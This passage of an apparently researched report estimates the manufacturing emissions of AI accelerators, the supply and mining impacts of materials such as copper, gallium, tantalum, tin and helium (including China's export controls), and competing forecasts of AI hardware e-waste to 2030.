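| Morand and colleagues' estimate | 0.7 |
| More cards: 3.84 million in 2024, close to fiscal 2025 | + 0.2 |
| Networking equipment, 10% of revenue | + 0.6 |
| Gaming, automotive and other products, 11% of revenue | + 0.7 |
| Hosts for 20% to 100% of cards | + 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Unexplained | + 2.6 to 3.6 |
| Purchased goods and services, fiscal 2025 | 6.0 |

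Differences in period and products thus explain a third to a half of the gap. The spending-based method probably explains some of the rest. If NVIDIA keeps about 75% of revenue as gross margin, as Epoch assumes, its products cost roughly $32 billion to make in fiscal 2025, and the emissions in its accounts come to 0.19 kilograms of CO2e per dollar of that cost. Epoch puts the production cost of a B200 at about $6,400. At that rate, the card would account for 1.2 tonnes, more than four times the 284 kilograms in NVIDIA's product footprint. High prices for scarce memory raise a spending-based estimate even if the factories emit no more.

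But estimating emissions from spending cannot be the whole explanation, because emissions per dollar of revenue fell by only about 7% after NVIDIA switched to supplier data for key components. Suppliers that divide their company-wide emissions among customers may include research, offices and new factories, which product footprints mostly omit. The purchased goods category also covers services, as well as components NVIDIA bought for cards it sold the following year. NVIDIA reports the category as a single number, and a breakdown by component would show which of these explanations matters most.

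### The card count for 2025 and 2026

Morand and colleagues left out Blackwell cards because they could not find die areas for them. NVIDIA's footprint for the B200 board makes an update possible.

Epoch's table ends on 26 October 2025, so the estimate for the remaining weeks has to come from a later figure. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) gives Epoch's estimate for the whole last quarter as 2.96 million "H100 equivalents", a unit that counts each chip by its computing speed. Subtracting the 0.72 million already in the table and dividing by 2.53, the number of H100 equivalents in one Blackwell card, leaves about 0.88 million cards for the remaining weeks.

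| NVIDIA cards sold in 2025 | Million | kg CO2e each | Thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H20 | 1.24 | 164 | 203 |
| Blackwell, to 26 October | 2.34 | 284 | 664 |
| Blackwell, rest of the year | 0.88 | 284 | 251 |
| Total | 4.46 | | 1,118 |

The B300, the later Blackwell card, has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200. At NVIDIA's 0.78 kilograms per gigabyte, the extra memory brings the total to about 1.2 million tonnes. The same method without this correction gives 0.65 million tonnes for 2024. The number of cards rose by 16% in 2025, while their total footprint rose by about 70%, so most of the increase came from a larger footprint per card. The figure in NVIDIA's accounts for fiscal 2026 is still almost eight times the total estimated from the card count.

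Estimates for 2026 rely on forecasts. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025) reports that the bank JP Morgan expected sales of 1.8 million Blackwell and 5.7 million Rubin GPUs in 2026. Treating a Rubin as a B200 with 288 gigabytes of memory gives 368 kilograms per Rubin and a total of 2.6 million tonnes for both chips. But the same forecast put 2025 Blackwell sales at 5.2 million, while Epoch's data put them at about 3.2 million. If the 2026 forecast is too high by the same proportion, the total would be 1.6 million tonnes.

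Delays to Rubin matter less. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecasts that Blackwell, mainly the B300, will make up over 70% of high-end shipments in 2026. The B300 has nearly as much memory as a Rubin, so replacing Rubins with B300s barely changes this estimate.

### Other chipmakers and the cloud companies

NVIDIA sells only about half of the world's AI accelerators by number. Epoch counts 2.35 million Google TPUs from January to early November 2025, and Google's life-cycle assessment covers all but 80,000 of them. Multiplying the assessment's figures by the units sold gives embodied footprints of 0.76 million tonnes for the accelerators, 0.58 million for the hosts and 0.26 million (16% of the total) for the data centre buildings. These totals are not directly comparable with NVIDIA's, because Google reports much higher footprints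 per chip.

Chips from the other makers are harder to count. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. Amazon, Huawei and AMD together delivered roughly 2.2 million accelerators in 2025, and none of the five published life-cycle assessments covers them. If each chip had the footprint of an H100, they would add about 0.4 million tonnes, bringing the world total for accelerators alone to about 2.4 million tonnes.

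Cloud companies' reported emissions cannot simply be added to these figures, because the same emissions can be counted more than once. The manufacturing emissions of one H100 can appear in TSMC's direct emissions, NVIDIA's purchased goods and Microsoft's capital goods. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta count the manufacturing emissions of the servers they buy as capital goods, a category that also includes new buildings. Google's accounts for 2023 do separate hardware manufacturing, but they combine servers with consumer devices.

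### Forecasts, and the comparison with running the hardware

TechInsights forecasts that emissions from making AI GPUs will rise from 1.8 million tonnes in 2024 to 21.6 million in 2030, or 8.7% of the semiconductor industry's total. It expects average emissions per unit to exceed one tonne by 2029. The company gives the growth rate as 64.5% a year, but that matches a twelvefold rise over five years. Over the six years from 2024 to 2030, the rate is 51%.

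The forecast's starting point is plausible because Epoch's sales figures and the manufacturers' product footprints give about 1.4 million tonnes for NVIDIA and Google in 2024, before adding other makers. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain because it assumes years of rapid growth in both sales and memory per unit.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, estimate that running AI data centres emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024. They project 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies, or 48.3 million if electricity grids follow a path to net zero by 2050. Manufacturing emissions in TechInsights' forecast would grow from 9% of these running emissions in 2024 to between 31% and 45% in 2030. These ratios overstate manufacturing's share over the hardware's life, because in a growing industry each year's purchases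 are large compared with the equipment already running.

Following one year's cards through their life avoids this problem. The NVIDIA cards sold in 2025 have a combined power rating of about 4.9 gigawatts, close to half the total for all the chips in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch estimates that a data centre's maximum draw is about twice the rating of its chips. If the sites average half of that maximum, the cards will use about 43 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity for four years emits 63 million tonnes of CO2e at 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids that supply Google, or 5 million tonnes at 31 grams, a very clean supply.

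| Manufacturing estimate for 2025 | Million tonnes | Share of total, average grid | Share of total, very clean grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 1.2 | 2% | 19% |
| Cards with servers, network and storage, at the *Green500* cluster's rate | 5.9 | 9% | 53% |
| All NVIDIA's purchased goods, fiscal 2026 | 9.3 | 13% | 64% |

The last row is too high for AI hardware alone because it includes gaming and other products, though it omits servers that other companies build. The middle row may be high for the newest racks, which share one host processor between two GPUs. On an average grid, running the hardware causes at least 87% of the emissions under every estimate. On very clean electricity, manufacturing ranges from a minor part of the footprint to most of it, depending on the estimate.

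## Trade statistics and mine reports: how scarce the raw materials are and what mining does

Carbon totals do not cover the risk of raw material shortages or the damage around mines. Evidence on shortages comes mostly from government statistics on production, trade and prices. Evidence on damage is much patchier and comes from field studies at a small number of mines. Neither separates AI's use of a metal from other uses, so any estimate of AI's share has to combine this evidence with the hardware data from the earlier sections.

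### How governments decide which materials are critical

A critical raw material is one that matters to an economy and whose supply is at high risk of disruption. The European Commission turns this idea into two scores:

economic importance = sum over all sectors of (share of the material the sector uses × the sector's value added) × substitution index

supply risk = [C(world) × R/2 + C(EU) × (1 − R/2)] × (1 − recycled share) × substitution index

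C measures how concentrated production is. The Commission squares each producing country's share and adds the squares, giving extra weight to countries that are badly governed or restrict exports. C(world) covers all producers, and C(EU) covers those that supply the EU. R is the share of its consumption that the EU imports. When the EU imports all of a material, the two concentrations count equally. The recycled share is the part of demand met by scrap from used products. Both substitution indexes fall when other materials can do the same job.

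The EU considers a material critical if its economic importance score is at least 2.8 and its supply risk score is at least 1.0. Copper missed the supply-risk threshold in the 2023 assessment, but the EU listed it anyway as a "strategic" material.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) used to choose critical minerals by combining scores for the likelihood of a supply disruption, dependence on imports and the vulnerability of the industries that use the material. For its 2025 list, it instead simulated disruptions and estimated their cost to the US economy, weighted by probability. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, reports that this method added copper, lead, potash, rhenium, silicon and silver to the list. The government then added boron, metallurgical coal, phosphate rock and uranium after comments from the public and other agencies.

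Neither method accounts for how much ore is left in the ground or how much damage mining does. A plentiful metal can therefore be listed as critical, and a metal whose mines poison rivers can be missing from both lists.

### Plentiful gallium and poorer copper ore

Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 grams per tonne. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of it, over a thousand times the roughly 900 tonnes produced in 2025. Yet China produces 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium.

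Refineries extract gallium as a by-product while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. In theory, producers cannot extract more of a by-product than the ore mined for the main product contains, however high the by-product's price. Gallium output is far below that limit, since the 900 tonnes correspond to the gallium in 18 million tonnes of bauxite and the world mines more than 400 million tonnes a year.

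The main constraint on supply is how few refineries recover it. Chinese plants can make 1,600 tonnes a year and ran at little more than half that capacity in 2025. Plants elsewhere could make about 120 tonnes but made 9. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing between 2013 and 2016. The idle capacity outside China suggests that plants there cannot compete on price. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but Chinese producers could undercut these too.

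Many countries mine copper, and together they produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025. Reserves of 980 million tonnes would last 43 years at that rate, but supplies could last longer because reserves leave out ore that is not yet profitable to mine. The USGS estimates identified resources at 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources at 3.5 billion.

Ore quality is a more immediate concern. A mine has to crush at least 100 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper if the ore contains 1% copper, and at least 200 tonnes if it contains 0.5%. Nearly all of that rock becomes waste. World copper mine output grew by only about 1% in 2025, according to International Copper Study Group data republished by JM Financial Services (2026). The group blames lower ore grades and accidents at two large mines, Kamoa in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Grasberg in Indonesia. Indonesia's output fell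 by 30%.

Prices are a poor guide to how scarce the raw materials are. Copper reached a record average of about $4.80 a pound on the New York exchange in 2025, but analysts attributed this mainly to uncertainty over US tariffs. Buyers moved copper into the country ahead of possible tariffs, and US stocks rose from 123,000 to 450,000 tonnes in a year.

### Twelve materials and their producers

The table covers seven materials with recent data available. Except for germanium, the shares come from the individual material sheets in USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The last column is the sum of the squared percentage shares, without the EU's adjustments for governance and trade. It would be 10,000 if one country produced everything and 1,000 if ten countries produced equal amounts.

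| Material | Main role in AI hardware | Largest producers in 2025 | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, mined | heatsinks, cold plates, wiring in boards and chips | Chile 23%, Congo 14% | 1,000 |
| Copper, refined | as above | China 48%, Congo 10% | 2,500 |
| Tin | solder | China 24%, Indonesia 21% | 1,400 |
| Tantalum | capacitors, thin barriers around copper wires in chips | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16% | 3,300 |
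| Tungsten | contacts between transistors and wiring | China 79%, Vietnam 4% | 6,300 |
| Gallium | chips that convert power, lasers for optical links | China 99% | 9,800 |
| Germanium | glass for optical fibres, some transistors | China nearly 60% | unknown |
| Helium | cooling wafers in the chip factory | United States 43%, Qatar 33% | 3,100 |

The germanium share is an estimate by the consultancy Project Blue, quoted in *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. The USGS gives no world total in *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) because most producers do not publish their output.

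The remaining five materials have very different suppliers:

- Rare earths are a group of metals used in the strong magnets of hard disks, fans and cooling pumps. China has mined about 70% of the world's supply in recent years and refines an even larger share.
- Gold coats connectors and contacts because it does not corrode. No country dominates, and the largest producer, China, mines little more than a tenth.
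- Palladium is used in plating and in some capacitors. Russia and South Africa together mine around 80%.
- Fluorspar is the mineral from which chemical companies make hydrofluoric acid and the fluorinated gases that chip factories use. China mines about 60%.
- High-purity quartz forms the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. Most of the purest grade comes from two companies' mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane stopped both in September 2024, and they resumed within about a month.

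Production is often concentrated in one country even when much of the ore is elsewhere. China was the largest producer of 39 mineral commodities in 2023, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), but its shares of the world's reserves were much smaller. For example, it mines 79% of the world's tungsten but has about half of the known reserves. Other countries could open mines, as Kazakhstan did in 2025, but this takes years.

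Official statistics also do not show how much of each material goes into data centres. The USGS divides US consumption into broad categories, such as electrical and electronic products (about 23% of copper) and hard-metal parts for cutting and wear (about 60% of tungsten). *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) attributes only 11% of US tin use to solder, whereas the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts solder at more than half of world consumption, according to Petromindo's *IEA sees firm tin outlook as Indonesia, Myanmar supply constraints persist*. The gap probably arises because most circuit boards are assembled in Asia, and it shows that one country's figures can be misleading for a global industry.

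### China's export controls as an experiment

Since 2023 China has restricted exports of several of these materials, and the restrictions are rough natural experiments in the effects of tighter supply. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | China requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | It bans most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
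| February 2025 | It introduces controls on selected tungsten products |
| April and October 2025 | It introduces controls on certain rare earths, then greatly expands them |
| November 2025 | It suspends the December 2024 ban and the October expansion for a year |
| November 2026 | It extends both suspensions by two months |

According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025), China imposed its 2023 and 2024 mineral export controls mainly in response to US restrictions on semiconductor technology, but used those of 2025 mostly as a weapon in the tariff war.

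China's commerce ministry suspended only the December 2024 ban and did not mention the 2023 licensing rules, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The White House, however, described the November 2025 deal as the effective removal of all controls imposed since 2023. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the ban on exports to US military users stayed in force.

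China extended the suspensions of its export controls when they ran out in November 2026. The rare-earth suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension for gallium and germanium runs until 27 January. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say the timing roughly matches the current trade truce with the United States. A Chinese trade researcher in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) calls the extension a sign of "continued goodwill". Buyers can now plan only about two months ahead, which gives them a reason to build up stocks.

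Three materials had controls for long enough to show up in annual data.

| Material | Price before | Price after | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, US import price per kg | $365 (2023) | $580 (2025) | US metal imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 in 2025 |
| Germanium metal, European price per kg | $1,392 (2023) | $4,100 (2025) | China's exports from January to September fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 7.5 in 2025 |
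| Tungsten concentrate, Rotterdam price per unit of 7.93 kg tungsten | $266 (start of 2025) | $551 (late 2025) | world mine output rose from 82,000 to 85,000 tonnes |

The gallium ban did not cut off American buyers. US imports of the metal more than doubled in the year of the ban, while reported consumption stayed at about 19 tonnes and consumers' stocks at 3.4 tonnes, or about nine weeks of use. Even before the ban, only 18% of US imports came directly from China. Most came through Canada, Japan and Germany, but China makes almost all new gallium, so much of this metal was probably Chinese gallium refined further in those countries. A ban on direct sales to one country has little effect while other countries can resell to it. US imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter in the year of the ban, but they had already fallen by more than half in 2023.

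This outcome is much milder than the forecast. The USGS had estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the US economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in the semiconductor industry. US imports of gallium metal in 2025 cost about $15 million. This gap explains why such a small market appears on lists of critical materials, but rerouted trade largely prevented the shortage described in the estimate.

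Germanium was different because the licences reduced China's exports to every country, and the total fell by 79% in two years. Part of the fall may reflect buyers stocking up in 2023 before licensing began. US imports of germanium metal dropped by two thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide from elsewhere rose by 55%, so the total fell by about a quarter. The price had almost tripled since 2023. Tolcin lists fibre optics as the largest US use of germanium, so the cables that link AI servers are more exposed to a shortage than the processors.

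The United States raised tariffs on Chinese tungsten products at the end of 2024, and the Chinese controls followed in February 2025 (Saloum, 2026, *Tungsten*). The tungsten price doubled later that year. The effect on server makers is tiny. At the Rotterdam price, the roughly 10 grams of tungsten in an ordinary server rose in value from about 34 to 70 cents. Chip factories pay far more for highly purified tungsten compounds, but the metal is still a negligible part of the price of an AI server.

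None of the three controls visibly reduced the supply of AI hardware. By the count in the previous section, NVIDIA sold about 16% more AI cards in 2025 than in 2024, although the gallium and germanium ban was in force for most of 2025. Sales might have grown faster without the controls, and the ban applied to the United States, while most accelerators are made in Taiwan and South Korea. This episode therefore shows that the industry can cope with more expensive metals and indirect trade routes, but not how it would handle a complete halt in Chinese exports.

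### Helium and tantalum in 2026

The war with Iran came closer to such a test, because it cut supply to every buyer at once. Helium is extracted with natural gas, and Qatar produced a third of the world's supply in 2025, according to Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026). Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that about 30% of world supply has been cut off since the war began. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from wafers because it conducts heat well and does not react with other materials.

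Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. It got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China temporarily stopped exporting helium on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*). By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more of their noble gases, including helium, from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

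American helium alone could not have filled the gap, because Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025 and total US exports were 38 million. Some users must have gone without. In the United States, balloons and airships use 17% of all helium, as much as semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres combined. Helium cost about $12 per cubic metre before the war. A chip factory can afford to pay many times that, while a balloon seller can't, so it is plausible that chip factories kept most of their supply. Customs data don't show whether any factory slowed down.

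Helium also shows that whether a material counts as critical depends on who assesses it. The USGS list of 2025 does not include helium, which makes sense because the US is the largest producer and a net exporter. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department classed it as critical only in October 2026, because of its role in chipmaking. A Taiwanese list with the same criteria would probably have had helium near the top years earlier.

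Tantalum had a separate shock on 28 January 2026, when the Rubaya mine in eastern Congo collapsed, killing miners. A week later, the price agency Argus put tantalum ore at $128 to $132 a pound, up 10% in seven days. The midpoint is about $287 a kilogram. *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026) gives a 2025 average of $180, though the two price series may not be comparable. By March the price was at its highest in more than two decades, according to Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026). Capacitor makers can switch to aluminium, niobium or ceramics, but these perform less well or cost more.

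### What mining does around the mine

The studies that Schön, Hoffmann and Becker reviewed give the best overview for most of these materials. The studies' methods differ in how well they can link the damage to a mine.

Tantalum mining in eastern Congo has the most serious reported damage and some of the weakest measurements. Schön and colleagues cite research that links the mines to deforestation, landslides at the pits and radioactive substances in local water. The same research finds that mines often open without an environmental impact assessment. With no record of the forest and water before mining, researchers can later describe the damage but can't measure how much of it the mine caused. Landslides also kill people, as the Rubaya collapse did. The armed group M23 has controlled the Rubaya mine since April 2024, which makes independent fieldwork even harder.

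The data on tin mining in Indonesia are better. Most of it takes place in the province of Bangka Belitung, on land and at sea, where dredgers suck up sand from the seabed. Studies there report fewer species, poorer water quality, an altered seabed and a higher share of dead coral on reefs (the coral mortality index). On land, mining leaves sandy soil with few nutrients, where little grows. Warm water and fishing also damage reefs, so the strongest evidence that mining killed the coral comes from comparing mined sites with similar unmined ones.

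Researchers sampled the air around Baotou, the centre of China's rare-earth industry, and found raised levels of rare earths in dust downwind of the tailings, the ground-up waste left after processing. This is good evidence that the rare earths came from the tailings, because few other activities put these elements into the air, but it does not show whether the dust made anyone ill. Rare earths also score higher for toxicity and acidification than many other metals in life-cycle studies, because separating them from each other uses large amounts of solvents and acids.

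Myanmar supplies much of the ore for the heavier rare earths that keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Miners there pump a solution of ammonium salts into hillsides and collect the metal-bearing liquid in open pools. Armed conflict keeps most researchers out, so they map the pools from satellite images, which show where the mines are and how fast they are spreading but not what is in the water. In 2025 Thai authorities measured arsenic above the safety limit in the Kok river, which flows out of Myanmar. Both gold and rare-earth mines lie upstream, so the samples alone can't show where the arsenic came from.

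Copper mining causes damage mainly through the volume of waste it produces. Crushed rock that contains sulphur turns rainwater acidic, and the acid dissolves metals that then reach rivers. Companies keep the tailings behind dams that have to hold for centuries. In February 2025 a dam at a copper plant in Zambia failed and released acidic waste into a tributary of the Kafue, one of the country's main rivers. Investigators can measure the damage from such an accident far more directly than the damage from slow seepage, because they know the date and can compare the river upstream and downstream.

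Gold does the most damage per gram. According to studies cited by Schön and colleagues, gold mining emits more than 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and small-scale miners release over 1,000 tonnes of mercury, which they use to bind the gold. With world mine output of roughly 3,300 tonnes, that is about 30 kilograms of CO2 per gram of gold. The 1.2 grams in an ordinary server would then account for about 36 kilograms, roughly a quarter of the footprint of an A100 card. The 0.043 grams in the card itself would account for little more than one kilogram.

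It is hard to decide how much environmental damage to attribute to by-product metals such as gallium, which is extracted when bauxite is refined into alumina. Refining produces about 1.35 tonnes of caustic red mud for each tonne of alumina, and a reservoir of this mud burst at Ajka in Hungary in 2010, causing lasting environmental and health problems. But refineries run to supply aluminium and would produce the same mud if nobody bought gallium. Assessors who divide the damage between products by price would assign very little of it to gallium. If they instead counted only the damage caused by producing an extra kilogram of gallium, they would assign it almost none beyond that of the extraction step.

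### Why ore can rarely be traced to a chip

A metal's origin is lost at the smelter, which melts together scrap and ore bought from many mines and traders. Scrap provides about 30% of the US copper supply and may account for as much as 30% of the tantalum that US primary processors consume. Capacitor makers then buy tantalum powder, board makers buy the capacitors, and contract manufacturers buy the boards. The tantalum in a finished accelerator could therefore come from several countries.

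Trade statistics don't show where a material was mined, because they record the country that shipped the product. The United States imports rare-earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but the ore was mined in Australia, China and elsewhere, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). China supplied 47% of US imports of tantalum metal and powder from 2021 to 2024, though it mines only about 3% of the world's tantalum.

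Even the figures for mine production are uncertain. Argus reports that prices in Rwanda jumped because the collapse at the Rubaya mine in Congo had stopped the flow of ore. This suggests that Rwandan traders depend on Congolese ore, so Rwanda's 16% share of world tantalum production in the official statistics probably includes some of it.

Companies respond to this problem by checking smelters, since there are far fewer smelters than mines. NVIDIA aims to use only "conflict-free" gold, tantalum, tungsten and tin. All the suppliers it asked returned its smelter questionnaire. NVIDIA checks the smelters they named against the results of independent audits by industry bodies, such as the Responsible Minerals Initiative and the London Bullion Market Association, and says it has removed smelters that did not comply. It also collects data on cobalt and mica.

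A separate system covers factories. Suppliers fill in a yearly self-assessment against an industry code of conduct, and outside auditors are supposed to visit them every two years. NVIDIA says auditors visited 93% of its strategic suppliers in the past two years. Quarterly reviews can influence how much business a supplier gets, and environmental and social performance makes up 5% of the score.

These checks show that a smelter has procedures for finding out where its ore comes from and that auditors looked at them, but not where a particular batch was mined. Even if every supplier replies, the answers are only as reliable as the papers that come with the ore, which traders can falsify when they mix smuggled ore with legal ore. The audits are also meant only to keep money from armed groups, so a tin smelter could pass while its dredgers destroy a reef. The conflict-free goal does not cover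 copper, rare earths, gallium, fluorspar or quartz.

### How much of the harm comes from AI

The simplest way to assign mining damage to AI is by its share of the tonnage. The sales figures in the previous section add up to about 9 million AI accelerators for 2025. The table assumes that each contained as much copper and tin as an A100 and that every eight came with one ordinary server. The server figures, including those for tantalum, tungsten and rare earths, are the ones Schön and colleagues quote.

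| Material | In the year's accelerators and servers, tonnes | World mine output in 2025, tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 13,500 | 23,000,000 | 0.06% |
| Tin | 250 | 290,000 | 0.09% |
| Tungsten | 11 | 85,000 | 0.01% |
| Tantalum | 0.3 | 2,500 | 0.01% |
| Rare earths | up to 6 | 390,000 | 0.001% |

These shares are too low, because AI servers contain more copper and rare earths than ordinary ones, and chip factories and board makers waste some of the metal they buy. The table also leaves out the data centre's cables, transformers and cooling plant, which contain far more copper than the servers. But the shares for copper and tin in the hardware would stay below 1% even if the estimates were ten times too low. The accident and lower output in Indonesia reduced the copper supply by 300,000 tonnes in 2025, over twenty times the amount in the table.

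For metals with small markets, a few grams per accelerator can matter. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the tantalum in an A100, since the laboratory that dissolved one did not report any. Each gram per accelerator would add 9 tonnes, or 0.4% of the world's tantalum, so several grams in each card's capacitors would push AI's share above 1%. One gram of gallium per accelerator would equal 1% of world output. The laboratory found 0.2 grams of palladium per card, which implies about 1.8 tonnes, or nearly 1% of the roughly 190 tonnes mined each year. Measuring the tantalum and gallium in a current server would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than measuring its copper again.

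AI's share of tonnage can also understate its influence, because extra demand raises prices and high prices bring in new miners. This is most likely for tin, whose price nearly doubled between January 2024 and early 2026. The IEA names the expansion of AI infrastructure as one source of demand for solder, together with electric cars and solar panels. But mine output also declined for a third year in 2025, by 0.7%, according to the International Tin Association's *ITA Tin Production Costs Report 2026* (2026), and Myanmar's production dropped from about 20,000 to 12,000 tonnes. A year's accelerators and servers contain only 250 tonnes of tin, so AI probably explains a small part of the price rise. The ITA report also examines how small-scale miners in Africa are responding to the high prices. Everyone who buys tin would share responsibility for some of the damage from that new mining, in proportion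 to how much their demand raised the price.

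## Forecasts of waste from AI hardware

No authority counts the AI servers that companies discard, so the published tonnages come from models. Forecasts for 2030 range from 131,000 to 13.1 million tonnes a year. The forecasters disagree about which equipment to count, how much of it companies will buy and how soon they will discard it.

### How a waste model works

A forecaster estimates how much equipment companies install each year, multiplies it by the mass of a unit, and applies a retirement curve, which gives the share of units that leave service at each age:

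waste in year t = sum over earlier years s of (units installed in s × mass per unit × share retired at age t − s)

E-waste researchers often model retirements with the Weibull distribution. The share of machines still in service at age a is e^(−(a/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k sets how tightly the retirements cluster. With k = 2 and an average life of three years, 8% of machines retire in the first year and 4% are still in service after six years. In simpler models, every machine retires at the same age.

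The table uses that simpler rule for an imaginary operator whose purchases start at 100 tonnes and grow by 50% a year.

| Year | Bought, tonnes | Waste with a three-year life | Waste with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 338 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 759 | 225 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,139 | 338 | 100 |
| 8 | 1,709 | 506 | 150 |
| Total, years 1 to 8 | 4,926 | 1,319 | 250 |

Doubling the hardware's life cuts the waste over eight years by 81%, but this only postpones disposal. The operator buys the same 4,926 tonnes in both cases, and all of it eventually becomes waste. A longer life permanently saves material when the operator also buys less. For example, an operator who needs a constant 600 tonnes of servers discards 200 tonnes a year if they last three years and 100 tonnes a year if they last six.

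### Wang and colleagues: from computing demand to tonnes

The first widely cited forecast was *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, which Peng Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. Co-author Asaf Tzachor told Physics World that they modelled the computing needed to train and use language models, then converted it into flows of material and finally into waste. They counted servers and their parts, such as processors, storage and power supplies, and assumed that a server lasts three years.

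Wang and colleagues forecast that generative AI would produce between 1.2 and 5.0 million tonnes of waste in total from 2020 to 2030, across four growth scenarios they called limited, conservative, moderate and aggressive. *GenAI's dirty secret* (Pam, 2024), a repost of a Register article, gives the yearly figures as 2,600 tonnes in 2023 and between 400,000 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030.

Researchers have calculated that keeping servers in use for one more year could cut waste by 62%, repurposing equipment and reusing processors by 42%, and making chips and models more efficient by 16%, according to *Garbage Out*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. All the measures together would avoid 86%, according to Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis*.

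Adding one year to a three-year server life can remove more than half the waste because waste is forecast to grow so fast. If every server retires a year later, each year's waste equals what the previous year's would have been. In the highest scenario, waste grows 2.67-fold a year on average between 2023 and 2030, so a one-year delay lowers any year's waste by 1 − 1/2.67, or about 62%. The match with the published figure may be partly luck, because if the two top figures belong to the same scenario, half of the 5 million tonnes falls in 2030 alone, and a one-year delay would remove 50% of the total. Either way, much of the saving comes from servers retiring in 2031 instead of 2030.

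Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste* that the best public data support Wang's conclusions. A June 2026 report from the United Nations University, described in The News International's *AI could generate e-waste equal to 250 Eiffel Towers a year* (2026), projects 2.5 million tonnes of waste a year from AI hardware. That equals the top of Wang's range, so it is probably the same estimate.

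### De Vries-Gao: from chip supply to tonnes

Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, objected that the industry could not build that many servers. Almost all leading AI chips need advanced packaging at TSMC, so its capacity limits how many can be made. From that limit, he estimated 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of waste a year by 2030 (VU Amsterdam, *New estimate of AI e-waste*, 2026).

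The two forecasts also differ in assumed server lifespan and in what they count as AI hardware, according to the trade magazine Resource Recycling (2026). De Vries-Gao assumes that AI servers last four to six years. He argues that Wang and colleagues treated every server with an AI workload as dedicated AI hardware, although many of these servers also do other work.

His result is about a tenth of Wang's highest scenario only, though Resource Recycling applies that ratio to the earlier projections in general. His upper figure is more than half of Wang's lowest scenario, which is 400,000 tonnes, and a moderately longer hardware life would account for the remaining difference.

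### The Basel Action Network: the whole data centre and beyond

In September 2026, the Basel Action Network (BAN), a Seattle group that campaigns against the dumping of toxic waste in poor countries, published a far larger forecast. *How Big Is the AI Waste Wave?* projects 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of retired equipment a year by 2030 and a total of 395 to 617 million tonnes from 2025 to 2050. BAN summarises the method in *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026).

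BAN bases its forecast on what the industry plans to build, including a McKinsey estimate of nearly $7 trillion in investment between 2025 and 2030. 3DM (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that BAN assumes 70,000 tonnes of equipment per gigawatt of capacity and cites McKinsey's upper forecast of 219 gigawatts for all the world's data centres in 2030. Servers, accelerators and racks make up 13% of the mass, and networking, storage, power distribution, backup power and cooling make up the rest.

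According to the Russian site ServerNews (2026), BAN assumes that operators replace accelerators every two to three years and discard the whole server with them. It also assumes that they replace network equipment every three to four years, backup power and cooling equipment every five, and power distribution equipment every eight.

BAN also counts phones, computers and telecommunications equipment that owners discard early because of AI, an effect it calls the "AI Waste Contagion". This waste would amount to 16.2 to 30.7 million tonnes a year by 2050, more than the 15.5 million from inside data centres.

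### Scope and assumptions in the 40- to 60-fold gap

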